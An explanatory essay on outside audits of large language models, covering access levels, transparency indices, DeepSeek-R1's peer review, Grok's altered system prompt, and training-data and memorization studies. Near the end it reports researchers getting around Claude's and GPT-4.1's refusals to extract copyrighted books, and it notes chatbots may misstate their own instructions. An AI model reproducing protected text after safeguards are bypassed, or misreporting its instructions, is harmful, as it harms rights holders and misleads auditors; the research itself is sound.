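# Auditing large language models from outside machine learning

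## What an outside audit of a language model is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. People ask them about symptoms, contracts and homework, and specialists in those fields have begun to test the answers. An outside audit is a systematic test of a model or product by people who did not build it and do not answer to its developer. An auditor chooses a set of inputs, scores the outputs by a stated rule and reports the inputs and scored outputs, so a screenshot of one bad answer does not qualify as an audit.

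Most of these auditors see only a small part of what they are testing, so it helps to know what the other parts are.

### From the training text to the answer on the screen

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the internet, through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. After pretraining, the network is good at continuing documents. Given a question about a headache, it may well continue with a second question,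 as often happens in text from a web forum.

In the second stage, post-training, developers use much smaller datasets to shape how the model answers. They may train it on example answers that people have written. They may also ask people to rate the model's outputs, fit a scoring function to those ratings, and adjust the weights so that later outputs score higher (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing Large Language Models* that the resulting general model serves many purposes and is hard for auditors to assess apart from the setting where it will be used.

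A chatbot surrounds the model with other software that can affect the answer. Suppose a person types, "I've had a headache for three days and my neck is stiff. Do I need a doctor?" The interface sends the question, often with earlier messages and stored notes about the user. A safety filter, usually a separate and smaller program, may scan the text for signs of an emergency or a forbidden request. If the company runs several models, selection software routes the question to a fast, cheap one or a slower, stronger one. The operator's system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally never sees, goes before the question. It may set the tone or require the model to recommend professional care. The model may call a search tool, which fetches web pages and adds their text to the input. The model then generates the answer token by token, usually with some randomness in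 each choice, so the same question can get a different answer a minute later. A second filter may check the answer before the interface displays it, perhaps with links or a warning.

Products differ in which of these layers they have and in what order. Users interact with the whole assembly, called the deployed system, so two people can ask about the same stiff neck and receive different advice even when the model weights are identical.

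### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can learn about the layers depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard terms. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect or alter the model's weights and internal activity, for instance by training it further to see what abilities emerge. Grey-box access falls between the two, such as when the auditor can see the probabilities behind each word. Outside-the-box access means information about how people made and run the system, including code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

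| Layer | Black-box access | White-box access to the model | Outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Traces in the answers | Traces in the weights | The data, or a description of them |
| Model | Its answers | Weights and internal activity | Training methods and test results |
| System prompt | Its effect on the answers | Nothing, since it is not in the weights | The text |
| Filters, search, model selection | Their combined effect, sometimes with links or notices | Nothing, since they are separate software | Code and settings |
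| Interface | What any user sees | Nothing | Design documents and records of use |

White-box access is easy to overestimate because it may cover only the model. A researcher who downloads openly released weights can examine the model's internals on a university computer, but this reveals nothing about the filters and instructions around the same model in a commercial app. Black-box access tests every layer together, so an auditor cannot tell which one caused a fault. If the chatbot plays down the stiff neck, the cause may be the weights, a system prompt that demands brevity, or a poor web page. Casper and colleagues make this point about input and output filters, and it is one of several reasons they think black-box access alone is not enough.

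Outside-the-box access also varies a good deal in value, from a short public summary of a model to the complete records of its training. Researchers use the terms for access differently. Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" for the fullest access, including access to documents, premises and staff. Casper and colleagues would class most of these as outside-the-box.

### Two kinds of outsider, three positions

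An auditor can be an outsider to the company that developed the model or to the discipline of machine learning, and the two senses are often conflated. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses the first sense, calling scrutiny external when the people who carry it out are not employees of the developer. A professor of machine learning who tests a company's chatbot is an outsider only in this sense, and a cardiologist on the company's payroll is one only in the second. The physicians, lawyers and linguists whose audits matter here are mostly outsiders in both. One reason to want them, according to Anderljung and colleagues, is that the models are so general that no single team could have the expertise to answer all the relevant questions about them.

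Outside auditors also differ in their relationship to the developer. Some work uninvited, with the same access as customers. They buy an ordinary subscription or download released weights, choose their own questions and publish what they find. Others are invited by the developer and get access that customers don't have, such as to a model before its release or a version without filters, usually on terms the developer sets. A third group works under contract, for a fee and within an agreed scope.

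Anderljung and colleagues argue that for scrutiny to be independent, a developer must give up some control over four things: who does the work and for what pay, which questions and methods they use, what access they get, and what happens to the results. An uninvited auditor decides nearly all of these except access, while a contractor may decide very little. A firm that needs the developer's permission to publish hardly counts as an outside auditor. Anderljung and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, whose external auditors failed to report its fraud partly because they lacked independence from its management.

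### Matched applications

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the outside audit as a research method to the 1970s, when economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. The method therefore owes less to accounting than its name suggests. In the in-person version, testers of different races, matched as closely as possible, apply for the same flat or job. Critics pointed out that no two people match in everything an employer might notice, and that testers who know the study's purpose may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result.

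Paper applications avoid both problems. In the best-known experiment of this type, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. For most advertisements, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. Then they counted invitations to interview.

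Résumés with white names drew a callback 9.65 percent of the time, 1.5 times the 6.45 percent rate for those with African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of work experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. No single advertisement would have revealed the pattern, because 83 percent of them produced no callbacks and in 3.5 percent of cases the employer favoured the African-American names.

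Because names were assigned to résumés at random, the name explains the gap in employers' responses. This inference doesn't require knowing what the employers were thinking, so the design also suits a language model whose workings are hidden. The auditor changes one feature of the input, holds the rest constant and compares the outputs.

Sandvig and colleagues argued for using the method on online platforms. They began with SABRE, the American Airlines reservation system, which travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's president, Robert Crandall, told the US Congress that this preferential display was why the company had built the system. In 1984, regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking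 criteria to anyone who asked.

Sandvig and colleagues argued that disclosing code would achieve less with a modern platform. Whole teams write the code, its behaviour depends on the data that flow through it, and investigators will not find a line that explicitly orders illegal discrimination. Programmers who had read the public part of Reddit's ranking code openly disagreed about what it did. Sandvig and colleagues therefore compared reading code with four other designs. Researchers can ask users what they saw, send automated queries ("scraping"), send queries from invented users ("sock puppets"), or recruit real people as testers. They preferred recruiting testers, largely because they feared that automated queries could expose researchers to prosecution under US law as it stood in 2014. Much of the later work on language models is more like scraping or sock puppets, with a script sending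 thousands of prompts, often written as if from invented people.

The older housing and hiring audits sample many landlords or employers, none of them important individually, to estimate how common discrimination is among them, whereas an algorithm audit usually has a single target. Sandvig and colleagues conclude that an algorithm audit resembles investigative reporting more than a survey, and that companies are likely to resist it. Having a single target also limits how far the results generalise. Bertrand and Mullainathan's advertisements led to many separate hiring decisions by separate employers, but two thousand prompts to one chatbot all test the same system. They can measure its behaviour on those prompts very precisely, but they provide no evidence about other chatbots.

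Surveys of the approach existed by 2021. For example, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) systematically reviews algorithm audits, and *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) surveys how to understand such systems "from the outside in".

### Machine behaviour

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues made the broader argument for bringing in other disciplines. The 23 researchers, who included economists, biologists, psychologists and political scientists, proposed studying machines much as ethologists study animals, by observation and experiment in particular environments. They borrowed a framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, who held that a full explanation of a behaviour has to cover its mechanism, development, function and evolution.

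Suppose a chatbot tells nearly everyone with a headache to see a doctor. The mechanism of this behaviour is whatever in the question and in the network's computation produces the advice. Its development is how the system acquired the tendency, perhaps from medical web pages in pretraining or from raters who preferred cautious answers. Its function is what the advice does for users or for the company that keeps it in place, such as lowering the risk of a lawsuit. Its evolution is the longer history of data, methods and market pressures that successive systems inherited. An auditor with black-box access can investigate part of the mechanism, namely which inputs trigger the behaviour. Investigating the rest mostly requires records that the developer holds.

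In a 2019 article, Rahwan and colleagues observed that the people who studied the behaviour of AI systems were mostly the people who had built them. These scientists may be excellent engineers, but few have formal training in experimental method, sampling or causal inference from observational data, and they tend to measure whether a system does its intended job. In *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Rahwan and Cebrian, both computer scientists, admit that colleagues in the social sciences had often shown them that their research questions were ill-formed or their conclusions too strong. Rahwan and colleagues also concede in the 2019 article that behavioural scientists are less likely to be able to judge the quality of an AI technique or describe an algorithm mathematically. Their argument supports mixed teams more than replacing one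 profession with another.

The article also warns that a machine's behaviour may be of a quite different kind from that of people or animals, so a method for studying them may not mean the same thing when used on a machine, even if it works on a person.

### Company, model, product

Mökander and colleagues divide audits into three kinds by what they examine. A governance audit examines the company's procedures, its records of how it developed the model, and who is responsible when something fails. A model audit examines the model after initial training, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least the model's performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, how easily somebody could extract its training data, and its truthfulness. An application audit examines a product built on the model and checks whether it is lawful and ethically acceptable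 in its intended use. This audit continues after launch because effects on users take time to appear.

The headache question and the physicians' grading of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, both belong to the application level. A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. Mökander and colleagues note that a model may score well on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 domains, and still be unreliable in a specialised field.

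Mökander and colleagues' scheme assumes that developers cooperate at every level, open their records and contribute their own expertise, whereas Sandvig and colleagues expected resistance. They disagree partly about what audits are for. Mökander and colleagues want audits to provide assurance, and they regard uninvited audits mainly as a way to expose harms. For most outside audits, their scheme is therefore more useful as a guide to what can be examined than as a procedure to follow.

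### Two ways for a sound count to mislead

An auditor can count everything correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if the test has poor construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the property it is claimed to measure. Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted to measure the effect of race, but they varied names, which an employer might also take as a sign of social class. They used birth records to look up the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relation between a name's social background and its callback rate, which supports their interpretation but doesn't quite settle it.

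External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the test. The 50 percent gap comes from replies to newspaper advertisements for a few kinds of sales and office job in two cities. Many people find work through acquaintances, and researchers cannot send fictitious applicants through that channel. If employers who hire that way treat race differently, the gap does not describe the labour market as a whole.

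## Reading released code, instructions and documentation

Developers publish parts of their systems, so an auditor can learn a good deal about a chatbot before prompting it, though each part is useful for answering only certain questions.

Training code is the program that produces a model. It can show what text the developer filtered out, what the training rewarded and in what order the stages ran. Inference code is the much shorter program that runs a finished model, using the weights to compute the next token from the prompt. Anyone who also has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model as often as they like or alter it. A published system prompt shows the operator's standing instructions. The developer decides what goes into a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, training and test results, and into a system card, which does much the same for a product, usually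 with more on safety tests.

Training details can help explain a model's behaviour. An early version of R1, a problem-solving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed languages in its answers. The DeepSeek-AI team suspected that the cause was the training text, which was mostly Chinese and English, and added a reward for keeping to one language (supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). In a test on a smaller model, that reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the coding scores. An auditor with only black-box access could have found the mixing but only guessed at its cause.

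### Why the code is not enough

In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) distinguish a model's weights, which are learned in training, from the rules its designers set in advance for how information passes through the network. The code contains only those rules.

Code alone may not be enough to predict a program's output, because the output can also depend on numerical weights. For example, a toy program might add one weight if the user mentions a headache and another if the user mentions a stiff neck, then print "See a doctor" if the total is above 1 and "Rest" otherwise. If a user mentions both symptoms, weights of 0.3 and 0.9 give a total of 1.2, and the program prints "See a doctor". Weights of 0.3 and 0.4 give a total of 0.7, and it prints "Rest".

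A reader can work out every answer of a two-weight model on paper. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so the practical way to find out what it answers is to run it. Reading the code reveals little about a model's answers, because models with different abilities can run on the same code. DeepSeek directs people who want to run R1 to the inference code for V3, an earlier model of the same size. V3 solved 39.2 percent of the problems on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, while R1 solved 79.8 percent.

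Having the weights also lets other researchers repeat a test on exactly the same model. This is the main reason Stoltz and colleagues, two sociologists and a computer scientist, advise social scientists to start with small, open models. They list 23 model families and mark 21 as having some downloadable weights, but the best-known products still can't be downloaded. Google, for example, releases the weights for Gemma but not for Gemini.

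### How open is "open"?

Companies often describe a model as open source when they have released little beyond the weights. The linguists Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse checked such claims item by item. With Alianda Lopez, they surveyed alternatives to ChatGPT in *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) and assessed how open the data, models, documentation and means of access were. A longer survey by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 45 text and image generators on 14 dimensions, including training data, code, weights, scientific papers and licence. They rated each dimension as open, partial or closed, and counted partial as half a point. *MusGO* (2025), which addresses the same problem for music generators, contrasts this graded approach with the Linux Foundation's framework, which sorts models into three tiers.

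Many of the systems described as open were "open weight" at best, with little or no information about training and fine-tuning data. BLOOMZ, from a large and mostly academic collaboration, ranked near the top for openness, and Meta's Llama chat models ranked near the bottom. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call claiming more openness than one provides "open-washing". They worry about it particularly because the EU's AI Act treats open-source systems differently from others.

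*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, finds that users judge a release by what they can do with it, above all with the weights, and care less about formal definitions. The materials an auditor needs depend on the question. A physician who wants to test the same model again next year can manage with the weights, but someone who suspects that the model was trained on the test questions needs the training data, or at least a reliable account of it.

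The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies, whereas Liesenfeld and Dingemanse score systems. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people build products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they built their main model, the model itself, and its use after release. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

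Some of that drop may come from changes in the test. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepared their own reports tended to score considerably higher. But Meta was not one of those six, and its score still fell by 29 points. OpenAI's fell by 14. Some companies also plainly disclosed less than before. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The decline is therefore fairly credible, although its exact size means little.

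Companies that release their models' weights do not always disclose much else. Among those that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies say most about their own tests of capabilities and risks, but often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the index's entry for the company, quotes DeepSeek's statements about its data sources but gives it no point for data acquisition methods, because a published statement counts as a disclosure only if it meets the indicator's standard.

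### DeepSeek-R1 under peer review

The data statements that scored no point had already been through peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper before a journal accepts it. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. R1 seems to have been the first major language model to go through this process, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report republished by Scientific American.

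After the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added technical detail, including on the kinds of training data and on safety. Media reports in January 2025 had claimed that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. According to the supplement, the training text for the underlying base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books, though some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

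DeepSeek says training R1 cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The supplement reports that 512 chips ran for about 198 hours for a first version and about 80 hours for R1, and that preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. These add up to the stated 147,000 chip-hours, which cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A referee can confirm from these figures that the arithmetic is right, but not that the chips ran for that long.

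DeepSeek's account of how it handled contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, has the same weakness. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The team acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases, so scores on tests from before 2024 may be too high. It therefore also tested R1 on AIME 2025, which came out after the training data's cutoff, and R1 solved 75 percent of the problems. That result is better evidence against contamination than the description of the filtering, because anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

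DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company could check it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples. He thought DeepSeek probably had no need to use them, because other laboratories had got good results with its recipe. Those results are reasonable evidence that the recipe works, but much weaker evidence of what DeepSeek did. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, an essay by a researcher in AI governance, criticizes the review process itself and calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits.

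For someone auditing a product, the safety figures may be the most useful disclosure. DeepSeek's own service checks each user message against a list of keywords. It sends suspicious conversations to V3 with eleven safety standards, which the supplement prints in full, and may then withdraw the answer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 scored 89.3 out of 100 for safety with this system and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek ran the test itself and counted every automatic refusal as safe. It attributes R1's poor results largely to copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Still, people who download R1 get only the model, which scored 35.0, and must add any filter themselves.

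### Grok's published instructions

DeepSeek planned the disclosure of its filter's instructions, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the system prompts of its chatbot Grok after an embarrassment. On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to users of the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, often under posts on other subjects. Two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. Neowin (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI did not name who made it. The company promised stricter checks and a monitoring team, and put the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

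If a chatbot keeps raising one topic and its published prompt contains an instruction to do so, that instruction is probably the full explanation. An auditor with access to the underlying model can confirm this by asking the same questions with and without the instruction. But the prompt is only one possible cause of a chatbot's behavior. When Grok later questioned the Holocaust death toll, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was to blame. The cause could also have been the weights or retrieved material, and files that xAI posted afterwards do not establish which instructions were running when Grok answered.

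Outsiders also cannot tell from GitHub whether the posted text is the text in use. The incident itself is a reason for doubt, since somebody had changed the live prompt without the company's approval. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier episode in February. An outsider can ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions, but it may leave some out or make some up. Testing whether it follows distinctive instructions in the posted text is better, though this would not reveal an extra instruction that xAI had left out of that text. A firm answer requires access to the company's servers or to records from them. Publishing prompts also does not make a company transparent in other respects, as xAI's score of 14 in the 2025 index suggests.

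### Neuroscience on a microchip

Weights are harder to misreport than a prompt because an auditor can download and examine them directly, but they are difficult to interpret. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of a neighbouring field, neuroscience, on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare what they found with the truth.

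Jonas and Kording worked with a simulation in which they could record each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, or switches, while it ran one of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Disabling some transistors stopped every game, disabling others made no difference, and disabling a few stopped only one game. Each transistor does a tiny, general job, such as part of an addition, which one game happened to need and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that those few were specialized for a particular game. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, although these had no direct role in producing the picture. The methods picked up real patterns, but none of them explained how the chip fetches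 an instruction and carries it out.

Outsiders who analyse weights can make the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in a network that is active whenever a user describes a medical emergency, and the model stops recommending a doctor when the researcher switches the unit off. The researcher could be wrong to call this an emergency unit, because it may do something more general that the advice depends on, such as keeping track of lists of symptoms.

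A neural network permits experiments that a brain does not. A researcher can copy the network, run it twice on the same input, record everything, change one number and put it back. Jonas and Kording could do most of this with their simulated chip, yet their analyses still failed to explain how it worked. The case that networks are easier to understand than brains is stronger when it rests on more specific interventions. For example, a researcher could run a model on two versions of the headache question, with and without the stiff neck, and copy the internal activity at one point from the first run into the second. If the advice changes from rest to seeing a doctor, that point carries information that affects the advice, at least for this question. The researcher can then predict what the same intervention will do on fifty new questions and test those predictions.

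Such predictions matter more for a language model than for the 6502. Anyone can check an account of the chip against its design, but nobody designed a language model's weights, so an account of them can't be checked that way.

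## Examining the training data

Training turns text into weights, and the text is much easier to read than the weights. An auditor who had a chatbot's training data could look up what it might have learned about stiff necks without prompting the chatbot. Few developers allow this, so auditors instead read large public text collections (corpora), infer what a secret corpus contains from a model's answers, or search private data under the owner's supervision.

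### What a public corpus contains

Most public corpora begin with Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. In a submission to a UK government consultation, Common Crawl estimated that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models, though it has an interest in a high figure. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes its main crawl engineer, who rejects the common claim that the archive contains the entire web and calls its share "very, very small". Baack, a Mozilla researcher who also interviewed Common Crawl's director, concluded that AI developers often use the archive without the care it needs, according to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*.

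Developers filter the archive before training on it. Google's C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from a single April 2019 snapshot. Its makers kept only lines that ended in punctuation, dropped documents with fewer than five sentences, used software to select English text, and deleted every page containing a word on a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the 365 million documents that remained in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

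The largest source of text in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them. In a sample of 175,000 pages, servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to who wrote a page, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

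Dodge and colleagues also compared C4 with a version made without the word list. This let them measure what the list had removed, which they could not have done from the finished corpus alone. The list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. By their counts, it deleted about 30 million documents (less than 8 percent of the total) but 42 billion tokens (more than a fifth). The deleted pages were therefore much longer than average, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

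In 2023, journalists at The Washington Post made C4 searchable by website. According to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, they first planned to sort the 1,000 largest sites by hand but found that these supplied only 8 percent of the tokens. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI then gave them the full list of 15.7 million sites. The journalists used a commercial database to categorize about two-thirds of them, and many of the others had gone offline. The programmer Willison (2023) looked up his blog and found that it supplied 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001 percent of the corpus. In *AI models have more than likely been trained on your website*, Friedman pointed out to her readers, many of them authors, that the list included b-ok.org, which had offered pirated ebooks until the US Justice Department seized it.

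Alex Reisner of The Atlantic identified the titles in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The magazine later published a search tool for LibGen, a far larger pirate library.

Corpora in smaller languages get less scrutiny, and checking them requires someone who reads the language. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had a language model look for systematic faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a corpus of more than a thousand languages. A native speaker then labelled sample pages without knowing which suspected fault each one illustrated. The labels supported six of the model's seven findings. The largest was a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3 percent of the 26.5 million documents and 12.3 percent of the words. The seventh finding was a group of sites the model suspected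 of being machine-translated, but their pages were no worse than pages chosen at random.

Audits like these can establish that a text is in a corpus, where it came from and what the filters removed. The findings apply to a model only if its developer trained it on that corpus. Google trained its T5 model on C4, for example, but OpenAI has not published the training data for GPT-4.

### Test questions in the training data

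A corpus search can also reveal the kind of contamination that DeepSeek tried to filter out. A model trained on a test item may recall the answer, so its score can overstate how well it would do on new items. Contamination can happen without cheating, because many tests use text from web pages that a crawler also collects, and people sometimes upload finished tests to public sites.

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for items from well-known tests, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. For tests that require a model to write something, such as a one-sentence summary of a news article, they found between 2 and 25 percent of the correct outputs. In a test that asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question, C4 contained 54 percent of the sentences but only 2 percent of the questions. A sentence reveals much less about the correct answer when its question is missing. Like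 DeepSeek's filter, exact matching misses paraphrases, so the true overlap is probably larger. Even an exact match doesn't show how many points it added to a model's score.

### From one answer back to its possible sources

An auditor who has a model's full training data can try to trace a single answer. Suppose the model replies to the headache question with "A stiff neck with a fever can be a sign of meningitis."

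The auditor first searches the corpus for every run of words in the answer and keeps the longest runs that occur there word for word. The auditor discards phrases such as "can be a sign of", which might appear in millions of documents and so are useless as clues. If "a stiff neck with a fever can be" appears in only forty, the auditor notes the web address and date of each. Perhaps thirty-one are copies of one hospital leaflet and nine are unrelated forum posts. The auditor then reads the text around each match, and may find that the leaflet is about small children while the user was an adult.

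OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, automates much of this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It relies on infini-gram, an index that can find a phrase of any length in trillions of tokens.

The leaflet is only a possible source. The model could have learned the same advice from thousands of pages that word it differently, which the search would not return, and it might have given the same answer if the leaflet had never existed. If a chatbot with a search tool gave the answer, it might have taken the words from a page it had just fetched.

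### Guessing the missing name

To check whether a secret corpus contains a particular text, an auditor can test whether the model reproduces details that it could hardly have learned elsewhere. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Soni and colleagues, who study literature with computational methods, designed such a test for 571 works of fiction. They picked passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained exactly one personal name, masked the name and prompted the model to fill it in, guessing if necessary. Each book's score was the share of 100 passages for which the model gave the correct name.

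In one passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family take baskets of seed yams, hoes and machetes to the farm after two or three heavy rains and begin planting. The man's name is removed, and thousands of names would fit the grammar, but GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo". To check how often the names could be inferred from the passages alone, a member of the team took the same test and scored 0 percent. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have scored 0.6 percent.

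A single correct answer is still weak evidence. Yams and machetes strongly hint at the novel's hero to anyone who has read a study guide, so GPT-4 might have named him without having seen this passage. The human baseline, which comes from one person, doesn't rule that out. High scores over 100 passages are more convincing, because few summaries mention so many minor scenes. GPT-4 scored 98 percent on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent on the first Harry Potter book. It averaged 2.0 percent on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

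Chang and colleagues could check the method on BERT, an older model with known training data. BERT scored 13 percent on *Fifty Shades of Grey* and close to zero on nearly every other book. One of its training sources, BookCorpus, supposedly contained free books by unpublished authors, but the team found the novel in a copy of it.

The scores also correlated with how often a book's sentences appear on the web, especially for books old enough to be out of copyright, so fame affects contamination. GPT-4 and its predecessor were better at estimating the publication year of books they had memorized, so a literary scholar who tested them on famous novels would overestimate their performance on obscure ones. Those models date from 2023, but *OWL* (2025), which used the same kind of test across several languages, also reports high scores for well-known titles and scores near zero for less prominent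 ones.

### Extracting whole books

Long passages are better evidence than names. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and law professors, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this through the whole book, moving forward ten characters each time.

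The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

Even if the model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a 90 percent probability, the probability of the whole passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. To see whether passages could reach such probabilities by chance, they ran the same procedure on four books published after the models' training. In one of these novels, no passage reached one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

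The results varied widely by book and by model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1 percent covered 91 percent of the first Harry Potter book but 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author had sued Meta. Both books are in Books3, which was part of Llama's training data. For Pythia 12B, which was also trained on Books3, such passages covered 0.4 percent of the Harry Potter book.

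Failure to extract a text from a model doesn't prove that the text was absent from the training data. A model can't store all of its training data and tends to retain text that appears often, so extraction may not detect a novel that appears only once. An author who finds nothing of her book in a model's answers has therefore learned very little about whether the developer used it.

Reproducing a passage from a book also doesn't prove that a model was trained on that book. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4's training data had included those words, but probably from other sources.

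Attempts to extract text from a commercial product can also fail because the model refuses. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four commercial models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request to continue the first Harry Potter book and reproduced 77 and 70 percent of it nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team got around their safeguards. Claude then produced 96 percent, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 percent. That low figure may reflect the refusal more than what the model had memorized. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

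*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes further training GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then testing them on books left out of that training. It reports coverage of 85 to 90 percent for some books.

Cooper (2026), the computer scientist who led the 2025 study, disputes this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper objects that it counts any match of five words or more, whereas researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries can also reveal the wording being tested. Given a summary in which Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh, a model can write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having been trained on the book, and the measure counts that as memorized text. Cooper says the researchers needed a control set of books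 published after the models were trained. They did run a different control, in which they trained GPT-4o on invented stories instead of real novels, and it still "covered" 19 percent of *The Handmaid's Tale*.

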